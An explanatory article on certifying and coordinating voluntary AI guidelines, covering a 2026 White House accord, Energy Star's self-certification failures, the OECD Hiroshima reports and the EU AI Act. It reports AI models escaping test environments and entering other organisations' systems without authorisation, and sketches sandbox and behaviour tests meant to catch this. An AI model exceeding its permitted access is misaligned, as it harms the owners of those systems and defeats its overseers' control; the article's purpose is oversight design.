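# Third-party certification and coordinating bodies for voluntary AI guidelines

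## Voluntary AI guidelines and who checks them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often sign voluntary codes and commitments on how to build and release their systems safely. No law requires them to sign, and usually nobody is responsible for checking whether they comply. Researchers and policymakers have proposed two remedies. One is third-party certification, in which an independent body examines a developer and states in writing that it meets a guideline. The other is a coordinating body, which compares and reconciles the guidelines, since they now overlap and sometimes conflict.

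### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX (some reports list SpaceX instead). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

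The text takes up about a page, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It concerns frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time, and commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they are as follows:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
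2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company deals with what they find.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause on hacking to recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar test incidents.

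The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to draw up new safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and said they would carry them out either way.

The Accord provides no penalty for a company that breaks these promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which ordinarily acts against companies that mislead consumers and would be an obvious candidate to pursue a developer that broke a safety promise it had advertised.

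Opinions differed mainly over whether the Accord was sufficient or only a first step. Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. Amodei, who had been arguing for slower development, called the pact only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach. Duball quotes him as saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions. If Pascal is right, better checks on voluntary promises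 would not change the developers' motives.

The Accord had no timetable for two months. The White House published one on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

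### Audits, certificates and the people who issue them

Press reports on the Accord use "standards", "audits" and "evaluators" loosely, and the differences matter for what the public can expect from it.

A guideline, such as the Accord, is a published set of practices that the law does not require developers to adopt. A standard is more formal because a recognised organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adopts it through a set procedure. Standards meant for certification are worded precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a firm or product conforms. An audit is a structured examination of evidence against criteria, which are specific requirements that an assessor can check. It produces findings but does not always lead to certification. In certification, an independent body publicly states in writing that the developer has met stated criteria.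 In accreditation, a higher body examines the certification body and formally recognises it as competent and impartial. In Britain, for instance, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits firms that certify companies to ISO standards.

Under these definitions, the Accord promises an audit but not certification. A company that hires its auditor by 31 December will have met that part of its commitment without being certified.

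In self-certification, which standards writers call a first-party check, a developer examines its own work and declares that it meets a guideline. This costs little and draws on the best information, because the developer's own staff can read the training logs, unpublished test results and incident reports. But they also have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants the work to pass.

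Customers can also check on developers. Before buying access to a model, a hospital group may send the developer a security questionnaire or negotiate a right to inspect. It has good reason to be strict because it will suffer if something goes wrong, but it focuses on its own risks. It will ask whether patient records are safe, and has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a chemical weapon. Few customers are large enough to insist on an answer to that question from a company the size of Google.

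The third possibility is a body that neither develops nor buys the model. It can ask questions on behalf of people who have no contract with the developer, which is most of the public. But it starts with less knowledge than the developer and depends on the developer for access. Such bodies also vary in how independent they are. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the text sets no qualifications for the role.

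In three of the Accord's four layers, the company checks itself. One of these is the board committee, whose members must be independent. For company directors, however, that ordinarily means independent of management, and they still owe their duties to the company.

### From guideline to withdrawal

A full certification system starts with a guideline and proceeds through criteria, evidence, a decision, a certificate, repeat checks and, where necessary, withdrawal of the certificate. The Accord's clause on hacking can illustrate how each step would lead to the next, though nobody has yet built such a system for it.

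Under the guideline, models should not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An assessor could not test this as written, because it does not specify which systems count, whose intentions matter or whether a single lapse is a failure. Somebody therefore has to derive criteria from it. One criterion might require developers to run every test of a model's hacking skill on machines with no route to the public internet, and to record each attempt by a model to get out. This would be a natural place to start, given how Anthropic's four incidents began.

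The assessor then gathers evidence from network settings, records of attempted escapes, interviews with engineers and perhaps its own experiment. Next, the certification body decides whether the evidence satisfies the criteria, and a careful body assigns this decision to someone who did not collect the evidence. If the criteria are met, the body issues a certificate naming the developer, the models, the version of the criteria and an expiry date.

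A month after certification, the developer may release a new model or rebuild its test environment, which makes the certificate out of date. The body therefore repeats its checks at intervals, in what are known as surveillance audits. If it finds a serious fault and the developer does not correct it, the body withdraws the certificate and announces the withdrawal.

A missing step early in the sequence undermines the later ones. Without criteria, two honest assessors can read the same records and reach opposite verdicts. If certificates are not rechecked and cannot be withdrawn, they reflect a developer's practices only on the day of assessment, and the developer has little to lose by letting those practices slip afterwards.

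The Accord has some of these parts and lacks others.

| Step | What the Accord and its timetable supply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Four layers of controls and audits | How often the signatories will revise them |
| Criteria | Minimum internal standards, company by company, by 31 January 2027 | Any criteria common to all six |
| Evidence | An assessment by an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when it must finish |
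| Decision | Reports to a committee of the board | What would count as a pass or a failure |
| Certificate | None | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |
| Repeat checks | Continuing oversight by the internal team and the board committee | When, or whether, the external auditor returns |
| Withdrawal | A duty on the company to fix what the auditors find | Any consequence if it does not |

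The most serious gap is the lack of shared criteria. Auditors judge whether controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what is intended. A developer whose modest controls work as designed would therefore get a better report than one whose ambitious controls sometimes fail. Six auditors could send favourable reports to six boards after each applying a different test. The timetable makes this more likely, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards to audit against. The regular meetings may produce shared criteria in time, but the Accord sets no date for this.

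The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. Without a certificate, customers would have to take the company's word for the result, much as before the audit.

### Two proposed remedies

A certification body checks whether companies have done what a guideline asks. For the Accord, it would turn the four layers into criteria that apply equally to Google and xAI, send assessors to both, publish its decisions and withdraw certificates from companies that no longer deserved them. That would close most of the gaps in the table. It would not establish whether the Accord's requirements are the right ones, since a developer can meet every criterion of a weak guideline. Certification may also be difficult in practice.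 Trump himself told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". His remark is at odds with the pact's requirement for an outside auditor, but it is a fair point, because an assessor can verify that a company has a monitoring team far more easily than it can verify what a model will do in untested circumstances.

A coordinating body instead determines which of the many guidelines counts. The White House alone has produced several. In July 2023, under President Joe Biden, it announced non-binding commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety noted at the time that these applied only to future models more capable than those then available. Outside researchers later scored how well the companies had kept the commitments, with uneven results. A voluntary framework for government review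 of frontier models followed in August 2026. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to it, and that the administration does not plan to publish it. The Accord came in September.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have accepted all three. None of the Accord's four layers mentions the earlier two documents, so it is unclear whether a company that satisfies the government's reviewers has also done part of what its external auditor will require, or must repeat the work. A coordinating body would compare the texts and record where they match and differ. It could do this without writing or enforcing any rules, but it would need access to the texts, and the August framework is closed to outsiders. The signatories' regular meetings are a small start on coordination. Amazon and Microsoft,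 which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign the Accord, and developers outside the United States have no part in it.

Certification and coordination depend on each other to some extent. A certification body has to know which guideline to certify against, and a developer that faces five overlapping guidelines will not want five separate examinations. A coordinating body can show that two guidelines have the same requirements, but not that anyone meets them.

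Voluntary AI guidelines and the idea of having third parties check them are both older than the Accord. In the second half of the 2010s, many companies, governments and professional societies wrote their own statements of AI principles. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 such documents, most of them published after 2016. The documents tended to use the same words, such as transparency and fairness, but to differ on what the words meant and how to put them into practice. Attention then moved to checking, and a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and many co-authors recommended work on how to conduct and pay for third-party audits of AI systems. The following year Peter Cihon and three colleagues proposed certification as a way to narrow the gap between what a developer knows about its system and what everyone else can see. Governments took up the idea in 2025 and 2026.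 California passed legislation on independent verification, and the White House used a pact that leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

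## What self-certification shows and what it misses

When no outsider checks whether a developer follows a guideline, the public has only the developer's declaration that it does. That declaration is evidence of compliance only if a developer that breaks the guideline would be less likely to make it.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses two terms from earlier research for qualities of an AI system that are hard for outsiders to judge. "Credence attributes", such as whether a system is biased, can be recognised only after repeated observation or at great cost. "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly a developer tested its system before release, can't be observed from outside at all. A hospital that uses a diagnostic model for a year may notice that it does worse with some patients than with others, but the hospital can't learn from the model's answers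 who inside the company had access to the model. AI guidelines consist largely of promises about testing, security and internal oversight, and nearly all of these are Potemkin attributes.

### The arithmetic of a declaration

Suppose that 100 developers sign a guideline and 60 comply. All 60 announce that they comply, and so do the other 40, because a false announcement carries no penalty and silence would look bad. A customer who knows these figures and reads one developer's announcement should still put the chance that that developer complies at 60%.

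Now suppose that an auditor examines all 100 developers. Auditors make mistakes in both directions, so assume this one passes 90% of the 60 compliant developers and 20% of the 40 non-compliant ones. That gives 54 deserved passes and 8 undeserved ones. A customer who learns that a developer passed can raise the estimated chance that it complies to 54 out of 62, or about 87%. If a laxer auditor passes the same 54 compliant developers but also 70% of the non-compliant ones, 28 passes are undeserved, and a pass raises the estimate only to about 66%.

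The general formula is Bayes' rule, which states how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Let *p* be the share of developers that comply, *a* the chance that a compliant developer produces the signal (a declaration or a pass), and *b* the chance that a non-compliant one does. Then:

probability of compliance, given the signal = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

For the careful auditor this is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 0.87.

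| Signal | *a* | *b* | Estimate after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration that every developer makes | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| A pass from the careful auditor | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| A pass from the lax auditor | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| A declaration that half of the non-compliant developers are afraid to make | 100% | 50% | 75% |

How informative the signal is depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. When the two are equal, the signal carries no information, whatever the value of *p*. The last row of the table matters for the defence of self-certification because it involves no auditor. If something deters half of the non-compliant developers from declaring compliance, a bare declaration becomes more informative than the lax auditor's certificate.

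These figures are invented, and real compliance is usually a matter of degree. Nobody seems to have measured *b* for an AI guideline, but American investigators once measured something close to it for household appliances.

### Twenty products that did not exist

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992 and later ran it with the Department of Energy. Until 2011 it worked mostly by self-certification. A manufacturer filled in a form with a product's energy figures, stated that the product met the requirements, and could then use the label.

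The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested what the Energy Star programme would accept. Its report, *Energy Star Program* (2010), describes how investigators invented four manufacturers, with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 fictitious products. Officials approved 15, rejected two and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended.

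One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description, since the energy figures were plausible and the software flagged only outliers. A computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. A dehumidifier raised a question because its claimed efficiency was 20% better than any similar product's on the list, but the fake company got the label after confirming the number by email.

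Officials approved three quarters of all the fakes, and 15 of the 17 on which they reached a decision. Both rates give a higher *b* than the lax auditor's.

The programme did require independent verification for four of the 20 products, but this stopped the fakes only when officials checked that the evidence existed. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after contacting the institute that had supposedly tested it and learning that it had not. They also rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification by a designated laboratory. A room air cleaner was supposed to meet a laboratory's safety standard for ozone, but officials approved it after an emailed assurance, without contacting the laboratory. Its picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The fourth product, a string of decorative lights, was among those that never received an answer.

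GAO's test used only fake products, so it could not show how many real manufacturers were lying. It also left out the controls that applied once a product was on sale. In their defence, officials said that the programme tested some popular models each year and that manufacturers tested one another's appliances and reported what they found. After competitors complained, the Department of Energy questioned how LG measured the energy use of some refrigerators and later ordered the company to remove the label from them, and the dispute went to court. GAO replied that the programme needed to prevent fraud before products went on sale, when these controls did not yet apply. The controls would be even weaker for AI, because a developer cannot get a rival's security logs the way a manufacturer can buy and test a rival's refrigerator.

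Self-certification of new Energy Star products ended within a year of the report. EPA (2010) told manufacturers in a letter that, from 1 January 2011, a certification body recognised by the agency would have to certify each new product before it carried the label. The agency had recognised seven such bodies by then. In most categories, products already on the market needed the same certification when their requirements next changed.

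Certification bodies also test products after they reach the market. In 2023 they tested 1,218 models, which led to 74 disqualifications (EPA, 2024). That is about 6% of the models tested, but the rate for all labelled products could be higher or lower, depending on how the bodies chose what to test. Some products evidently fell short even after an outside body had approved them. There is no comparable figure from the years of self-certification, so these numbers cannot be used to measure how much third-party certification improved compliance.

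Energy Star has since become a popular example in AI policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, presented it as a model for certifying AI systems. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) cited the label's wide adoption and energy savings but did not mention the alarm clock. Those savings go back to 1992, so they cover both the self-certified years and the later ones and are poor evidence for either arrangement over the other.

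### What companies published about their White House commitments

Nobody has planted a fictitious AI developer in the same way, but researchers have studied the quality of real developers' statements about themselves.

By the end of 2024, 16 companies had signed the eight White House commitments of 2023, which covered subjects such as security, public reporting and red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept them. The commitments were too loose to score as written, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers then scored every company on every indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a source and a quotation for each score. Even with these narrower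 indicators, the two agreed on only 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that is too high to fit the company scores it describes.)

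A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. The researchers relied on the companies' own documents and left out journalism, leaks and outside analysis, so a point does not prove that a company kept its promise. They also gave credit for a helpful step even where the company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Scores were highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies received full marks there because they made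 no models that produce either.

The scores therefore measure disclosure more directly than conduct, and what companies disclose depends partly on their commercial interests. All 16 companies had published accounts of what their models can do, information they would also want to publish to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could be credited with sharing information with the government, based on their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. They may have behaved better than the others or simply had more staff to document what they did.

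Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done about each part of it. The Group of Seven (G7) governments had already set up a regular reporting system for a different guideline.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The code has 11 recommended actions, including identifying risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, to find a way to monitor whether companies apply the code. The resulting questionnaire launched in February 2025. Organisations fill it in each year and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The answers are published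 in full.

The OECD does little checking itself. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire are listed publicly with their logos, though the OECD warns that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD may remove an organisation whose conduct turns out not to match its report, but it does not look for mismatches, so someone else would have to find them.

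The list on the OECD website has 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, the latest dated 19 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and a preparatory school in Korea filed in both years. When OECD (2026) announced a revised questionnaire in May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, and they can still report.

For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the first 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of them. They found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies described how they govern AI without clearly separating what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge whether the programmes worked. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave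 less detail than others and pointed readers to documents on their own websites, which they can change at any time.

The questionnaire's wording was partly to blame. Many questions asked whether the organisation does a certain thing, and a company with a privacy policy could truthfully answer that it has one. The revised version adds tick-boxes to the free text. This makes answers easier to count, as OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains, but the ticked answers are no better verified than the written ones.

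Unverified answers can still be informative when they are unflattering. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of those told the OECD that they have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, according to OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. A company gains nothing by leaving out a safeguard it has, so the gaps are easier to believe than the claims. Some organisations may have answered in a hurry, though. Bogen and colleagues want companies to state whether anyone independent has audited any part of a report and, if so, who did it, when, and with what result. Readers could then tell which parts rest only on the company's word.

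### A system that its builders certified themselves

A developer can also self-certify far more rigorously than by answering a questionnaire. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed, repaired and reassessed a facial emotion recognition system. The system was made for an art installation that changes a film according to the emotion it detects in the viewer's face through a webcam. They took their criteria from a catalogue by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a long structured questionnaire covering six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed only reliability and fairness because they lacked time for other areas of similar risk.

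The original software was no longer in development, so the researchers rebuilt its model as a baseline. The model sorted faces into four emotions and got about 54% right, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing. Further testing showed that its average confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it rated all four emotions equally likely. The accuracy figure alone, which made the model look weak but usable, did not reveal this. The training images also came without any record of age, sex or race, so nobody could tell whether the model worked equally well across these groups.

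The researchers then built a larger model, added training images and labelled them by demographic group. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 79%. The gap between men and women was under four percentage points, and the largest gap between racial groups was just under eight. The researchers judged both gaps acceptable and concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

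It did so despite an accuracy of only 46% for people over 70, against more than 68% for everyone younger. The researchers reported this openly. They could not find more training images of old people, reasoned that the elderly were not the installation's main audience, and said the flaw would need fixing before certification for other uses. That may be sensible for an art installation, but it was a developer's decision about its own system, on a point where a stricter reading would have meant failure. A company with a product to launch would face the same choice with much more at stake.

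The exercise is evidence that self-certification can help improve a system. The builders found a serious fault that the headline accuracy had hidden, and they could fix it because they controlled the code and the data. In an earlier attempt on the original software, they could only list its defects. The result is weaker as evidence for outsiders. Autischer and colleagues note that independent certification would have validated the system further.

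### Where European law accepts a provider's own assessment

The result also fell short of the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and the provider of a high-risk system must complete a legally defined conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The Fraunhofer catalogue is neither an accepted assessment procedure nor a harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has officially recognised, and a system built to it counts as meeting the matching legal requirements. The full set of these standards was not yet ready. The researchers had also not set up the quality management system or the monitoring after release that the Act requires.

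Under Article 43 of the Act, the providers of many high-risk systems may assess those systems themselves. This procedure, called internal control, is open to companies that make AI for hiring, marking exams, judging creditworthiness or running critical infrastructure, and to providers of listed systems for policing, migration and the courts. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark without an outside body examining the system first.

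Biometric systems, including emotion recognition, face a stricter rule. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. A company selling the emotion recognition system before the standards exist would need an outside assessor, however well it had done on the Fraunhofer catalogue. AI that forms part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure, which often includes an outside check.

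Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the standards were running late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and biometrics and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The procedures apply to systems intended for particular high-risk uses, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so a developer cannot use these procedures to self-certify a frontier model as such.

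Unlike a voluntary pledge, the EU's version of self-certification is legally enforceable. The provider still makes the declaration itself, but a false one is risky. The provider must keep documentation that authorities can demand to see, and breaches of its duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The case for self-certification

The most obvious argument for letting developers certify themselves is cost. *Passing the stress test for energy efficiency* (2011), in the trade magazine *Electronic Design*, reported that manufacturers had begun to worry about the expense when Energy Star brought in outside testing. Testing a dishwasher takes far less work than examining how a company trains and guards an AI model. Bogen and colleagues found that small companies could struggle to spare the staff even to complete the Hiroshima questionnaire.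 If recognition required a full audit, the largest developers could afford it most easily.

Self-certification is also fast. The half-hour approval of GAO's fictitious monitor was a failure of checking, but the same speed would benefit an honest manufacturer with a real product. AI developers release and revise models so often that an outside examination could be out of date by the time it ends, while a developer's own staff can repeat a test the same day a model changes.

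Confidentiality matters most for security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a full public account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief. Staff who already have access can check those protections without revealing them to anyone new. But this is an argument against publication more than against outside assessors, who can sign confidentiality agreements and publish only their conclusions. It also does little to justify disclosing nothing, since at least one company met each of the security indicators Wang and colleagues used, based on public documents.

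Legal liability is the strongest argument because it acts directly on *b*. Cihon and colleagues note that liability and audits can sometimes offset the conflict of interest in self-certification. In the example of the 100 developers, if fear of punishment kept three quarters of the non-compliant ones from declaring, a declaration would raise the estimate from 60% to about 86%. A pass from the careful auditor would raise it only slightly more, and would require paying for 100 audits.

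Energy Star shows how easily that deterrent can fail. Officials told GAO that manufacturers would hesitate to submit false figures because lying to the federal government is a crime. Some of the programme's forms carried a warning about this but cited the wrong title of the United States Code, and others had no warning. The threat of prosecution is also a weak deterrent if nobody checks the figures, as 15 approvals for non-existent products suggest.

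AI pledges are also harder to enforce. The law that Energy Star officials relied on covers false statements to the government, but developers often make their safety claims to the public, and a consumer-protection agency would then have to show that the claims were misleading. It could do this for a precise claim, such as that a company's test machines have no route to the internet, because an investigator can look for one. But some of the 2023 White House commitments were vague, such as "empowering trust and safety teams" and "advancing privacy". A company that had done very little could declare that it had done both, and no prosecutor could prove otherwise.

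## Turning a guideline into criteria that can be checked

Vague wording makes a guideline hard to assess. Fairness, for example, is a goal of many AI guidelines. Suppose a company uses a model to shortlist job applicants from two groups of 100, with 50 qualified people in the first group and 30 in the second. A model that made no mistakes would shortlist 50 people from the first group and 30 from the second. It would treat qualified applicants alike, but members of the first group would be much more likely to get an interview. To shortlist 40 from each group, the model would have to reject at least ten qualified people in the first and accept at least ten unqualified people in the second. Each result fits a common definition of fairness. An assessor told only to check for fairness would have to choose between them, and another assessor might choose differently.

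The Accord's request that companies monitor their models' capabilities has the opposite problem, because hardly any company could fail it. A company would meet it if an employee looked at one test score a year. The Accord does not specify how often a company should look, or what it should do if it finds that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

Writing criteria takes four steps. The writer splits the principle into separate claims, names the evidence that would support each one, and sets a pass rule, the result that counts as success. Because AI changes quickly, the writer also sets a date by which someone must revise the criterion or drop it. Splitting a principle reduces disagreement but does not end it. Researchers who broke the 2023 White House commitments into yes-or-no indicators still disagreed at first on almost a quarter of the scores.

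### Four criteria from one clause of the Accord

The Accord's clause on hacking, under which models should not access technical systems in unintended ways, can be taken through all four steps.

The word "unintended" is difficult to define. If a customer tells a model to break into a bank, the customer intends the access, but the developer presumably does not and the bank certainly does not. If a security team tells a model to attack a machine that the team owns, nobody has reason to object. A workable definition would treat access as unintended unless the developer or customer approved it beforehand and the owner of the system permits it.

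The clause then splits into four claims: the developer has decided what each model may reach, barriers keep the model within those limits, the model does not go beyond them when it has the chance, and the developer notices and repairs failures. The table turns each claim into a criterion. The criteria and their numbers are illustrations, and a real certification body would need to justify its own.

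| Criterion | Evidence | Pass rule | Revise within |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access list.** Before any run in which a model can use a network, a named manager approves a list of the systems it may reach. | The lists, matched against the developer's log of runs | All 50 runs that the assessor picks at random have a list dated before the run began | Two years |
| **Barrier.** The model's environment blocks and reports any connection to a system that is not on the list. | Connections that the assessor attempts from inside ten environments | Every attempt fails, and an alarm reaches a member of staff within 15 minutes | One year |
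| **Behaviour test.** A model with an opportunity to enter a forbidden system does not take it. | 300 trials on a mock network, each with a stray password or an unprotected machine within the model's reach | No forbidden access in any trial | Three months, or at the next model release if that is sooner |
| **Incident log.** The developer records every known breach of a list, tells the system's owner and corrects the cause. | The log, compared with the alarm records and with messages to owners | Every alarm the assessor samples has an entry, owners heard within 72 hours, and no repair is overdue | Two years |

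The access list is the easiest criterion to check, but it shows only that a manager made a decision, which engineers may have ignored. A manager could also approve "the public internet" and leave almost nothing forbidden, so the criterion would need to require that systems be named individually.

The barrier test gives evidence that the control works, but only against the routes the assessor thinks of trying. A skilled model might find others, for example by exploiting a flaw in a server it has permission to use and continuing from there to systems that are off the list. The assessor also learns nothing about an eleventh environment that an engineer sets up the following week.

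The limits of the behaviour test can be calculated. Let *q* be the share of such opportunities that a model would take. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no break-in during *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, that chance is about 5%. After 300 clean trials, then, an assessor can rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, *n* clean trials rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*. (The same rule applies to the access lists: 50 runs in perfect order are compatible with up to about 6% of all runs having no list.)

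A ceiling of 1% is not very reassuring for a model in heavy use. If the model had 100,000 such opportunities a month, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 break-ins. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, an assessor would need about 300,000 clean trials. A rule that allows no failures will also sometimes reject a fairly good model. A model that breaks in at only one opportunity in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing the 300-trial test. The calculation also assumes that the mock network resembles real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both.

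An incident log shows how a developer responds to the breaches it knows about. An empty log could mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed. Passing therefore depends on how a developer handles incidents, regardless of how many it has. If developers failed for having incidents, those worst at detecting them would pass most easily, and Anthropic would have been penalized for finding the four cases it disclosed.

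The criteria make up for some of one another's weaknesses. The list defines what the barrier must block, the barrier's alarms help the assessor judge whether the log is complete, and the log may reveal routes that the barrier test missed. A certification body should therefore require a pass on all four. If it averaged the scores, a developer with excellent records could be certified even if its model breaks into other people's computers.

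The revision dates vary because some criteria become outdated faster than others. A rule about who signs a list can stay useful through several generations of models, but a behaviour test may become too easy or too familiar within months. Cihon and colleagues suggest that an expert body should meet periodically to update a programme's criteria, and that programmes could include sunset provisions, which close a programme if nobody updates it. Without such a provision, a certification body could keep earning fees from an obsolete test.

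### What a certificate can cover

The four criteria apply to different things. The access list and the incident log cover an organisation's processes. The barrier is part of a system, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions and surrounding software. The behaviour test covers the model itself, but only under the test conditions. If a certificate does not state which of these it covers, readers may assume it covers more than was checked.

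In 2021 Cihon and colleagues examined seven AI certification programmes and proposals and sorted them by what they certified. Most were new or unfinished, and several have changed since.

Two programmes certified individuals. Queen's University in Canada had designed a two-day course for executives, and Finland offered certificates for a free online course, Elements of AI, which had attracted more than 500,000 people by 2021 and later passed a million. A more recent example, the Certified AI Insurance Credential, opened enrolment in September 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk & Insurance Education Alliance Opens Enrollment for Certified AI Insurance Credential* (2026). Cihon and colleagues thought this kind of certificate gave the weakest assurance, because knowledge of AI safety and fairness methods goes out of date quickly and a person who has it may still do poor work.

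Other programmes certified organisations. In 2021, Danish business groups and a consumer council launched the D-seal, a label for IT security and responsible use of data. Australia's chief scientist proposed a "Turing Certification" for both companies and their low-risk AI systems, but the idea seemed to have stalled by 2021.

AI systems attracted the most interest. Malta's government opened a scheme in 2020 that certified an AI system for one stated use. In most cases the system needed a software "harness" to contain specified failures and a "forensic node" to log its activity. Nobody had applied when the paper appeared. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, was developing a quality mark that it now offers as CertifAIEd. The European Commission's 2020 white paper had proposed compulsory outside assessment for high-risk systems and, as Cihon and colleagues read it, voluntary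 self-certification for the rest. The resulting AI Act instead allows many providers of high-risk systems to assess themselves.

Cihon and colleagues rated outside certification of organisations and systems above self-certification for accuracy. The ratings were their own judgements, based on research into other industries, at a time when AI certification programmes had almost no results to examine. None of the seven programmes they surveyed certified the processes by which an organisation manages AI, a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 has since filled.

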